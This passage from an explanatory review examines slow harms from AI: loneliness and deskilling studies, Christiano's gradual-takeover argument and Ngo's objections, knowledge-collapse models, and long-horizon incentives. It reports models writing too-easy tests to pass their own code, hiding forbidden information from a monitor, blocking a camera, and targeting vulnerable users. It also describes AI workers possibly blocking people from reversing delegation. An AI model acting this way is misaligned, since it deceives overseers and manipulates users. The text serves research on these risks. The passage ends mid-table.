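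Other studies have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2026) reports that talking to a companion chatbot made people feel less lonely, and one of its studies found this repeatedly over a week. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which students with access to Flourish, a well-being app, did better on positive emotions such as calm than students without it, though the app made no difference to anxiety, anger or depressed mood. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people whose assistant had personal information about them reported slightly higher well-being at follow-up than those whose assistant had none.

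Another question is what people would have done without the assistant. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States who were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They blocked access to more than 30 assistants, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Relative to the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. They spent about as much time working. Two weeks after the break ended, they were still less lonely, although only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey.

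Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that when they didn't have it, they asked friends, relatives or colleagues instead. The assistant's answers may have been excellent, and flattery may have played no part in the loss. If so, rating the answers could not have revealed the loss, which fits Denton and colleagues' concession that training is only part of the cause.

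The participants knew which group they were in, and people who give something up for two weeks may expect to feel better. In open-ended replies, 42% of those who took the long break said their social lives had changed little or not at all. The break also didn't improve people's mood or broader well-being.

These results are compatible with the finding that chatbots relieve loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues tested how lonely people respond to talking with a companion chatbot, while Zhao and colleagues tested how regular users manage without an assistant. A chatbot can make someone feel less lonely on a given evening and still, over several weeks, lead them to spend more evenings alone.

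Experiments of this kind rarely last long enough to show what happens over a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and 439 of them again about a year later. It reports that sustained companionship with AI predicts lower well-being, by way of less contact with other people. But the users chose to use the service themselves, so the link may have another cause. A failing marriage, for example, could lead someone to see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more. The researchers corrected statistically for the 63% who didn't return. This helps only as far as their model of who drops out is right.

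Repeated use can also change how people regard an assistant. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days, with some receiving personalised advice. How close people felt to the model, and how competent they thought it was, depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. A test with a single conversation would miss this. The researchers randomised only the personalisation and gave everyone all five sessions, so some of the change over the week could come from people growing used to the study itself.

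### Skills that fade or never form

Owners of AI systems that advise professionals usually judge the systems by how fast and how well the work gets done. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, spent a year studying one such system in a hospital group with five sites. It drafts cancer patients' radiation plans, which specialists then review and adjust. The system succeeded by the usual measures. Planning became 15% faster, the plans improved, and staff reported more confidence.

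After a few months, some of the staff began to worry. One specialist told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting," and admitted to approving plans too quickly. Ehsan and colleagues borrow a medical term and call such changes *asymptomatic effects*, meaning shifts in behaviour that standard performance metrics don't detect and that cause no alarm at first. In their account, these effects developed into chronic harms as clinicians lost manual skills and became less sure of their professional identity.

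The idea describes a slow harm well and explains why a hospital's dashboard would miss it, because the dashboard records the quality of plans that specialists make with the software. The evidence for the harm is more limited. The study had 42 participants and used 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which people thought aloud as they worked. These methods can reveal a problem that nobody was measuring, but they can't show how much skill anyone lost or separate the software's effect from that of other changes that year. A hospital could find out whether its specialists are losing skill by having them plan a few cases unaided before the software arrives and every few months afterward.

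Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their four Polish centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

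A fall of six percentage points is serious if the AI caused it, but this was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. The total number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed.

Randomised experiments on skill avoid these problems but are much shorter. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a code library they had never used, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant hadn't saved a significant amount of time either. People who asked it to explain things did better than people who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so the more curious programmers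 might have done better anyway.

Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. Some participants had AI help for about ten minutes before the researchers took it away. They then did worse, and gave up more often, than those who had worked alone throughout. It seems more plausible that they had missed some practice, or resented having to do without help what had just been easy, than that their abilities had decayed in ten minutes. Either effect could wear off within the hour or become a habit with daily use.

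The evidence on assistants as a whole has the same pattern:

| Study | Random assignment? | Length of exposure | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | About 10 minutes | Unaided performance, giving up |
| Shen and Tamkin | Yes | One coding session | Quiz score without AI |
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes | One eight-turn chat | Willingness to make amends |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Yes | One 20-minute chat | Well-being two to three weeks later |
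| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Two weeks without AI | Loneliness and social contact |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes | Three weeks | Satisfaction with social life |
| Budzyń and colleagues | No | Three months | Detection of growths without AI |
| Ehsan and colleagues | No | One year | Clinicians' accounts of their skills |
| *Living with AI Companions* | No | About a year | Well-being |

The randomised studies in the table lasted three weeks at most, and the longer studies were all observational. Claiming that assistants cause harm over months therefore means extrapolating from the short experiments or trusting that the observational studies ruled out other causes. Extrapolation could mislead in either direction, because people might learn to discount flattery, as they learned to ignore adverts, or small effects might add up. Zhao and colleagues found a hint that effects accumulate, since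 the break reduced loneliness more for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, although hours of daily use made no difference. But the researchers didn't assign people to open accounts early, and people who chose to may differ in other ways.

### If the tool is always there

Few people can still do long division quickly, and hardly anyone minds. Similarly, it may not matter if doctors get worse at working without AI, provided they never have to work without it. In that case, testing them without it would measure a skill nobody needs, and it would be better to measure how well the doctor and the AI do together.

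This is a good reply for many skills, and it gets better as AI improves, but it assumes that the tool will stay available and unchanged. Outages are usually short, but in April 2025 the advice ChatGPT gave changed noticeably from one day to the next, and people who had stopped forming their own opinions were poorly placed to tell.

Denton and colleagues point out that the expertise that AI use may erode is also what people need to supervise AI effectively. Suppose a planning system makes a serious mistake in 5% of cases and a specialist catches 80% of those mistakes, leaving uncaught mistakes in 1% of cases. If the specialist's skill declines until they catch only 40%, that figure rises to 3%. To bring it back to 1%, the system's own error rate would have to fall to about 1.7%. That could happen quickly, given how fast AI is improving, and once the system is nearly perfect, the specialist's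 decline will make little difference to patients. Until then, a hospital that relies on the specialist to catch mistakes may be less protected than it thinks. Shen and Tamkin's results fit this concern, since the programmers who had used AI fell furthest behind on questions about debugging, the skill they would need to find mistakes in AI-written code.

In the colonoscopy study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, compared with 28.4% before the tool was introduced. This rough comparison suggests that doctors using AI did no better than they had earlier on their own. However, the difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the heavier workload could also explain it.

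An experienced radiation oncologist whose skill has faded could presumably recover some of it with practice, but a trainee who has used the software from the first day may have no skill to recover. Trainees will eventually replace the people who can still tell when a plan is wrong. If the trainees' plans look as good as everyone else's, the hospital could take a whole career to find out whether they can recognize a wrong plan themselves.

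The reply also doesn't cover abilities that people value for more than their output. Someone could have an assistant write every apology to her sister, and the apologies might be better than her own, but the sister presumably wants her to have thought about what she did. In Zhao and colleagues' study, people sought practical help from friends and coworkers during the break that an assistant could have given, probably faster. The tool's constant availability had removed their reason to ask other people.

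## The argument that measurable goals displace unmeasured ones across society

One person asking an assistant instead of a colleague has little effect on everyone else, but some researchers worry about what would happen if most people, companies and governments handed over their thinking to AI. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, wrote the best-known version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He describes how society could gradually lose the ability to shape its own future without any sudden AI takeover.

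### Christiano's premises

His argument has four premises:

1. AI is much better at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly than goals they can't.
2. Organisations that use AI to pursue measurable goals do well, so they control more and more of what happens.
3. As they push harder on these measures, the measures stop tracking what people value.
4. People eventually lose the ability to notice the problem and correct it.

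Christiano uses the example of a voter called Bob to show that some goals are easier to measure than others. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime. Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency by searching through huge numbers of strategies.

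He then imagines where this could lead. Police forces try to reduce complaints and make people report feeling safer, and eventually do so by hiding their failures and intimidating people who complain. Companies pursue profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. For a while, people cope by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. But as the economy gets more complicated, they need AI for this oversight too, and they have to choose that AI by results they can measure. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they really are getting richer.

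There is good evidence that individual systems can optimize a measure until it stops tracking what people want. Click-ranked feeds and the flattering GPT-4o update both did this, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes gives a general reason to expect it. Applying this to police forces and legislatures is an extrapolation. The claim that people will lose the ability to correct course is conjecture, and so far companies have corrected course several times. YouTube stopped ranking by clicks alone, Google showed fewer adverts, and OpenAI withdrew its update within days. But in each case the company's staff still understood the product, and Christiano expects that to change.

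### Ngo's objections and Christiano's replies

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, criticised the argument in a 2021 essay and debated it with Christiano in the comments.

Ngo doubted that the pressure towards measurable goals is strong. GDP is easy to measure, yet politicians ignore most of what economists recommend for raising it. The biggest technology companies have enough cash to survive without maximising every metric. Economic growth also depends heavily on innovation, which is hard to measure. Crude targets can also backfire, since a company that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth.

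Christiano replied that if AI makes measurable goals easier to achieve than other goals, the organisations that pursue them will succeed more often and control a growing share of resources. He said he wasn't predicting fiercer competition, and added that long-term survival and wealth are also easy to measure. This is a good answer to the point about bankruptcy, but it also implies that some slow harms are less likely. A company that maximises its profits over 20 years has a reason not to drive its customers away, although it may have no reason to protect anyone else.

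Ngo also argued that a long-term case against AI must show that AI's harms outweigh the help it gives people in steering society. Better search engines, translation and economic analysis should make it easier for people to get the future they want. He said he would have raised the same objection centuries ago to a warning that machines would overtake human muscle power.

Christiano agreed about the benefits but said his claim concerned relative influence. Until now, human reasoning has been almost the only thing steering the future, and AI could help people enormously while taking over most of the steering. He thought muscle power was a poor comparison because it serves all long-term goals equally well, while automated reasoning may serve some better than others. His reply therefore depends heavily on the premise that AI will be better at goals that are easy to measure. If AI were equally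 good at goals that are hard to measure, people could do a smaller share of the reasoning and still get the future they wanted.

Ngo argued that an AI system would need broad planning abilities to get away with extortion or stop surveys from revealing police failures, and that developers could probably train such a capable system to follow vague instructions. Christiano answered that he had never meant to limit his argument to narrow systems. Even if a system understands exactly what it is doing, he argued, its developers choose it by trial and error, so they can select only for results they can check. This clarification made Ngo more sympathetic, and he removed the section on Christiano from one version of his essay.

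Ngo and Christiano still disagreed about how well slow evaluations would work. Developers need cheap, fast feedback for training, but they can study a deployed system much more thoroughly. Ngo imagined academic disciplines spending years studying the effects of the most powerful systems. A system never trained on those evaluations would have had little opportunity to learn to fool them. Christiano expected developers to train on slower results as well, and thought they could realistically collect 10,000 past examples of one-year plans.

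One comment in the discussion imagines developers who train a system on people's judgements after a week and test it on their judgements after a year, although the judgement after a century is the one that matters. A system might pass the one-year test and still do badly over the century. Nobody can rule this out by testing beforehand, because the test would take a century.

Christiano doesn't consider failure inevitable. His essay describes what would happen if researchers failed to align AI with people's intentions. In the discussion, he estimated the chance that developers who really try will get helpful behaviour that carries over to new situations. His lower bound was 25% or 50%, and his upper bound was 50% or 75%.

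If the measures drifted badly, people might not be able to replace the systems later. Christiano gave two reasons on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk. Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other workforce to turn to, and the AI workers could stop them from reversing the change. The lack of an alternative would make a reversal very expensive. The possibility that AI workers would block it is closer to the second half of Christiano's essay, which is about systems that seek influence for themselves. If the AI workers did not resist, the damage would be permanent only if events moved too fast for people to respond. Christiano thinks they might, because he expects change to accelerate dramatically.

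### If institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if every AI system followed its instructions. In the paper's view, economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers, who then have money to spend, and around 60% of US GDP goes to labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, competition will push institutions to use it and leave them with less reason to look after people. Citizens could still vote and boycott companies, but with less leverage.

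Fixing one institution can also weaken people's influence over another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need. But they now depend on the government for that income, and it no longer needs their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues keep Christiano's premises about adoption and the loss of correction but don't need his premise about measurable goals. They add the premise that institutions serve people's interests mainly because they depend on people. Giving each AI system a better objective would therefore not be enough to prevent disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues looked in chatbot conversations for a different kind of disempowerment, which concerns the judgement of individual users.

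The historical evidence for the new premise is mixed. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and so can be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Ngo also gives reasons to doubt that groups gain rights mainly by being needed. Britain ended its slave trade at great expense. He thinks moral concern among people who already had power explains most changes of this kind, though he acknowledges an opposing view. No country has ever run without human labour, so history can't show what would happen if one did.

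### Small disruptions and a final trigger

Christiano and Kulveit et al. both describe futures in which people lose influence while the economy continues to grow. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, is more concerned with collapse. She contrasts *decisive* risks, where a sudden event such as an AI takeover causes the catastrophe, with *accumulative* ones. In the latter, many smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses, gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

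Kasirzadeh's hypothesis adds a threshold to the argument. It also includes harm from misuse and accidents, so it doesn't require anyone to have chosen a bad objective. The crucial premise is that damage builds up faster than society repairs it. Suppose resilience starts at 100 points and each disruption removes 5. If society regains 3 points before the next disruption, only 20 are left after 40 disruptions. If it regains all 5, no damage accumulates. Kasirzadeh leaves it to other work to locate the threshold, so her hypothesis identifies a possible path to catastrophe without showing how likely it is.

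Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues both model feedback that makes things worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. People who expect to lose their jobs or rights will organise against it, and there may be serious conflict. The verdicts and laws against social media feeds are a small example of this resistance, though they came years after the feeds and mostly left the ranking objectives unchanged. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect competitors to displace anyone who holds back. Neither side has shown whether resistance or competition would be stronger.

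### How good answers could erode shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of one such slow harm. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds slightly to what the profession knows. That addition is too small to benefit the doctor, so the doctor makes the effort only to get the case right. If AI gives accurate advice about the case, the doctor has less reason to make the effort, and the profession learns less.

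General knowledge also goes out of date. In the model it changes according to

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + λIeₜ) + Σ²

where X is the precision of general knowledge, e is each person's learning effort, I is the size of the community that pools what it learns, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how much the world changes in each period. If everyone stops learning, X gradually falls to zero.

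The table below shows where the model settles in an example with invented numbers. A decision succeeds only if a person gets both the general part and the case-specific part right. An AI accuracy of 1 means the AI supplies as much information about the case as people have before making any effort. Σ² is 0.1, the model's other constants are 1, and effort changes in proportion to the reward for it.

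| AI accuracy | Learning effort (no AI = 100) | General part right | Case-specific part right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 72% | 72% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 63 | 66% | 79% | 53% |
| 1 | 41 | 61% | 85% | 52% |
| 2 | 18 | 52% | 92% | 48% |
| 4 | 4 | 37% | 97% | 36% |
| 8 | 0.2 | 18% | 99.7% | 18% |

A little AI help improves decisions in the long run, but a lot makes them worse, even though the advice about each case keeps getting better. The early results would be misleading. If AI with an accuracy of 8 were introduced overnight, the success rate would jump from 51% to 71%, because people would still have the general knowledge they had built up before. The rate would fall back to 51% after about 12 periods and then keep falling towards 18%.

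Knowledge declines smoothly in this example, but it can collapse, though only if people's effort is very sensitive to its reward. The elasticity must be above 4, which means that a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by more than a third. When general knowledge is scarce, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people only halve their effort, so knowledge can recover, but with an elasticity of 6 they cut it to an eighth, and knowledge falls further. More accurate AI raises the level of knowledge below which the collapse begins, and above a certain accuracy knowledge collapses from any starting level. The exact threshold of 4 depends on the mathematical functions that Acemoglu and colleagues chose.

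According to the Stone Center's plain-language summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), the model's results support a temporary moratorium on AI agents while knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. A less drastic option is to help people pool what they learn, which always improves welfare in the model. But for large communities, the AI accuracy that society can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of community size (I), so each further increase requires a much larger community.

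### What the model assumes

The model doesn't depend on a badly chosen objective, because the AI in it gives each person useful advice. It does depend on several other assumptions, some of them doubtful. In the basic version, AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is already wrong in parts of science. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention AI's role in designing proteins. When they let AI produce some general knowledge, general knowledge still erodes but no longer falls to zero.

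The model also assumes that advice about a case is worthless to someone without general knowledge. This is plausible for a doctor who must interpret a recommendation, but less so for an investor whose AI agent understands markets and makes the trades itself. The agent would still need up-to-date general knowledge, so the assumption matters less if AI can also do the research that provides it.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticises the model for treating each generation as a set of identical people who never overlap with the next. Some people learn and teach whether or not it benefits them. In the model, even a small fixed amount of such effort would prevent general knowledge from disappearing, although that knowledge could still decline greatly.

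Some evidence suggests that AI reduces individual learning, including the experiment in which programmers who used an assistant scored lower on a quiz afterwards. Evidence that shared knowledge shrinks as a result is much weaker. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) discusses a study in which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter, relative to similar sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may have stopped working through problems in public, but they may also have moved the same discussions to private chats and company wikis, or used the time they saved to solve harder problems and share the results.

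Kallel and El Louadi therefore want researchers to measure how much people reduce their effort as AI improves. This would be useful, but it differs from the elasticity that has to exceed 4 for a collapse, which measures how strongly effort responds to its reward. To test for a collapse, researchers would also need to know how much each improvement in AI reduces that reward. Most estimates from data on individual workers put the response of working hours to pay below 1. If learning effort responds similarly, a sudden collapse is unlikely, but the table assumes an elasticity of 1 and still shows a severe decline.

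## Why lengthening the horizon brings risks of its own

Scoring an AI system on outcomes over a longer period helps with some harms. YouTube, for example, explored longer horizons partly to avoid click-bait. But a system scored on a person's satisfaction over several years can raise its score either by serving that person better or by changing them so that they are easier to satisfy. A short horizon makes changing people less rewarding, but it also leaves slow harms out of the score.

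### When it pays to change someone

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one his AI system shows him scores −100, because he judges it by the preferences he has at the time. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores 100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two, 100 after three and 800 after ten. If showing him none scores 0, a system that counts only one step leaves Bob alone, while a system that counts three or more converts him. By then he is happy with what he sees, so asking him would not reveal a problem.

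Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person who can change only once and can't change back. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always do better by changing the person. This is because the gain continues indefinitely and eventually outweighs any temporary loss. If changing someone loses 100 points and then gains 0.1 points a day, the gain makes up for the loss after 1,000 days.

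A longer horizon can also discourage influence such as click-bait, which erodes users' trust and so lowers later rewards. In general, a long horizon favours changes that make people easier to please and discourages those that make them harder to please. Whether a change makes people easier to please is a poor guide to whether it is good for them. For example, a viewer who learns to recognise lazy journalism may become harder to please.

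### A simulated feed

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested recommenders on simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. At each step, a user chose from a list of items, and their tastes then drifted towards those they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers made users' choices more predictable in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users' tastes there.

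Researchers trained a myopic recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another, using reinforcement learning, to maximise engagement over time. The long-horizon recommender moved users' tastes far from where they began and concentrated them in one part of the range of possible tastes. The myopic one had the same effect, but much more weakly.

The researchers then scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a feed of random items, which stood in for having no recommender. They also trained a "penalised" version of each recommender to maximise the sum of all three scores.

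| Score according to | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes with a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender earned 42% more engagement without the penalty than with it (7.49 against 5.28), so a company that measured only engagement would prefer the unpenalised version. But judged by their original tastes, users got nothing from what they chose, and the combined score was 6.33, against 16.05 with the penalty. That comparison favours the penalised version, because the researchers trained it to maximise the combined score. Comparing the two unpenalised recommenders is fairer, since neither was trained on that score, and the myopic one did better, with 9.69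 against 6.33.

Even the myopic recommender shifted its users' preferences, though it wasn't rewarded for doing so. Its users scored their items at 5.71 by their new tastes and only 1.99 by their original ones. With a penalty on preference shifts, the long horizon became an advantage, probably because avoiding a later shift takes planning.

A real company would have to estimate people's tastes from their behaviour. When the researchers did this, the penalised long-horizon recommender still did better than the unpenalised one. But their estimates were least reliable for the unpenalised recommender, which most needed checking. They estimated its combined score at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, while their estimate for the penalised one was about right.

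The study shows that a long-horizon system's incentive to manipulate users can be strong enough to matter, and that the resulting manipulation can go unnoticed if only engagement is measured. It can't show how often real feeds manipulate people, because its users were simulated and the researchers chose a setting in which such a system would act on that incentive.

### Whose preferences to count

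Changing which preferences the objective counts doesn't remove the problem. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight possible objectives and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be much use. The system may itself have produced a person's final preferences, and an objective based on their initial ones can rule out changes for the better.

Scoring by a person's initial preferences can even lead the system to make that person miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that maximises his original wishes would encourage him to become a poet and to remain one.

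The most cautious objective allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would find at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, that means doing nothing. As a compromise, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting both how quickly a system may shift someone's preferences and how far it may shift them in total. The total limit is essential for preventing slow harms, because a feed that could move users' tastes by only one degree a week could still move them by 52 degrees in a year.

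### Chatbots that aim for return visits

Companies often measure long-term value by retention, meaning whether users come back. Denton and colleagues point out that retention was the usual choice when recommenders moved away from clicks, and that it can worsen problems such as addiction.

In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) studied retention at Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. They trained a model to predict how users would behave after each reply, including whether they would agree, gain an insight or return within days. They then used different combinations of these predictions to choose among candidate replies, and tested the results on simulated users.

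Choosing replies by predicted return visits alone raised predicted retention by only 0.78 percentage points, because a visit days later gives little basis for preferring one reply to another. Rewarding user agreement alone raised it by 1.47 points, almost as much as the 1.54 points from a mix of 26 signals. But when only agreement was rewarded, the simulated users wrote 2.4 fewer words per message and expressed less distress. Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower distress to users confiding less rather than feeling better. A company that judged the chatbot only by predicted retention would see little difference between flattery and a more balanced approach.

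The company then trained a chatbot on the mix and tested it for three weeks, with about 6,700 real users in each group. The share of users who returned after seven days rose by 2.6 percentage points, and users showed more signs of insight. Earlier research on Ash had linked greater use to improvements in depression, but this trial didn't measure symptoms. Retention is an awkward goal for such a product because someone who recovers may stop using it.

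Training on whole conversations doesn't fix a flawed reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that when this training used only the reward model, performance on a separate evaluation called MindEval rose at first and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The same happened when training on single replies.

Harm can also fall mainly on a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A company that checked a few dozen conversations at random could easily miss this.

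### When a myopic learner invests in the future

A designer might try to avoid these incentives by setting the discount factor γ to 0, which makes the system myopic. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that this may not be enough. They call an incentive *hidden* when a learner behaves as if it were absent, and warn that changing the training procedure can reveal it.

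In one of their tests, a learner chooses at each step whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 points but raises the next one by 1 point. Always defecting earns −0.5 per step, while always cooperating earns 0. Since the benefit of cooperating comes later, a truly myopic learner should defect. For a news feed, cooperating might mean showing an article that gets fewer clicks now but makes readers more predictable tomorrow.

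Ordinary myopic learners defected. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier choices, scored higher and spread through the population. Each learner's updates still used only immediate rewards, but the selection between learners favoured those that gave up some immediate reward for a larger one later.

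The problem can arise without this selection. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even with γ at 0. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so the algorithm credits the current action with the benefit of the previous one.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose articles could change readers' interests and drive some readers away. With population-based training, its predictions were more accurate, but readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster than without it. This difference appeared only once the recommender was more than 60% accurate, so a test on a weak system might have missed it.

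One proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's investment goes to another. In the simple tests, this brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary myopic learners, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation. The method also assumes that the copies don't affect one another, which may be false on a real site where users talk to each other.

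Product teams may create a similar incentive by hand. Suppose a company trains 20 myopic recommenders and keeps the one with the best retention after three months. If one of them happens to make users more dependent, the company has a good chance of keeping it. This selection is probably weaker than an automated procedure that runs for many rounds. Long A/B tests can help a company notice slow harms, but they can also select for manipulation if the company chooses the recommender with the most engagement.

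### Taking the long view from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to combine myopic training with foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method works as follows:

1. The system takes an action.
2. An overseer predicts how useful the action will be for what comes later and gives it an approval score. The overseer can be a person, a trained model or even a research team, but must not base the score on what the action led to.
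3. Training makes the action more or less likely according to its immediate reward plus the approval score. Later rewards have no effect on it.

For Bob, the first conspiracy theory would score −100 plus the overseer's forecast. The 100 points from each later theory would not count, so the system would leave him alone unless the overseer strongly approved of converting him. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, each new theory would earn 100 points immediately, and the overseer's disapproval would have to outweigh that.

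Farquhar and colleagues prove that this training gives the system no incentive to control future situations or rewards. The system still has an incentive to win the overseer's approval, possibly by making an action look better than it is.

Three experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning part of its reward by passing its own tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

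In another experiment, a model had to summarise loan applications without a detail it wasn't allowed to use, then decide on each application from its summary. Ordinary training, unlike MONA, taught the model to hide the detail in the summary's wording, where a monitor didn't detect it.

The third experiment was a simple game in which an agent pushes a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects the box. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and push in a second box for extra reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the original researchers' published data, the agent cheated this way in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training and in none with MONA, which led to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

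Those figures depend on an ideal overseer. Heath replaced it with a program that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. With the best version, the agent still never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that fails at most things has few chances to cheat. Heath used far less training than the original experiment and mostly ran each set-up once, so longer training might improve the agent or bring the cheating back.

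MONA has other drawbacks. The overseer won't approve a good plan they can't understand, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. MONA also doesn't prevent flattery that wins approval in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues intended it for much more capable systems and advised against using it for those of 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most cheating.

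### Harms the overseer doesn't foresee

MONA removes the incentive for plans whose early steps are rewarded only through later ones. Many slow harms don't involve such a plan, because each extra advert, late-night video or flattering reply is rewarded straight away. Anderson and colleagues cite an account of a user whose late-night chat with an assistant became all-consuming over several days, and whose sleep and eating deteriorated. An assistant could cause this just by choosing the most encouraging reply each time.

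MONA protects against such harms only as well as the overseer can forecast them. In the earlier app example, each promotional message gains 1 point and then loses 0.02 points a day. An overseer who knew this and looked 100 days ahead would stop the messages. An overseer who thought the loss was only 0.005 points a day would subtract just 0.5 points, and the app would send a message every day. A system trained on 100 days of real rewards could learn the true loss even if nobody had thought of it.

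Letting the overseer learn from results too can undo the protection. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model completed the task. The hidden messages came back because they led to higher-scoring decisions.

A safer option would be to study long-term effects before training, perhaps with a year-long experiment on a different system, and use the findings to improve forecasts. This wouldn't reveal harms that only the new system causes. If the overseer updated the forecasts every year based on how well the new system had done, those updates could gradually select for manipulation, as population-based training did, but people could at least inspect each update before using it.

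Nobody seems to have tested MONA on a harm that takes months to appear. Heath suggests testing it on recommender systems that gradually shift users' preferences, and expects the main difficulty to be creating an approval score that reflects what users really value.

### What each choice leaves uncovered

The choice of horizon therefore depends on which harms the designers expect:

| Choice | Harms it can prevent | Harms it leaves uncovered |
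|---|---|---|
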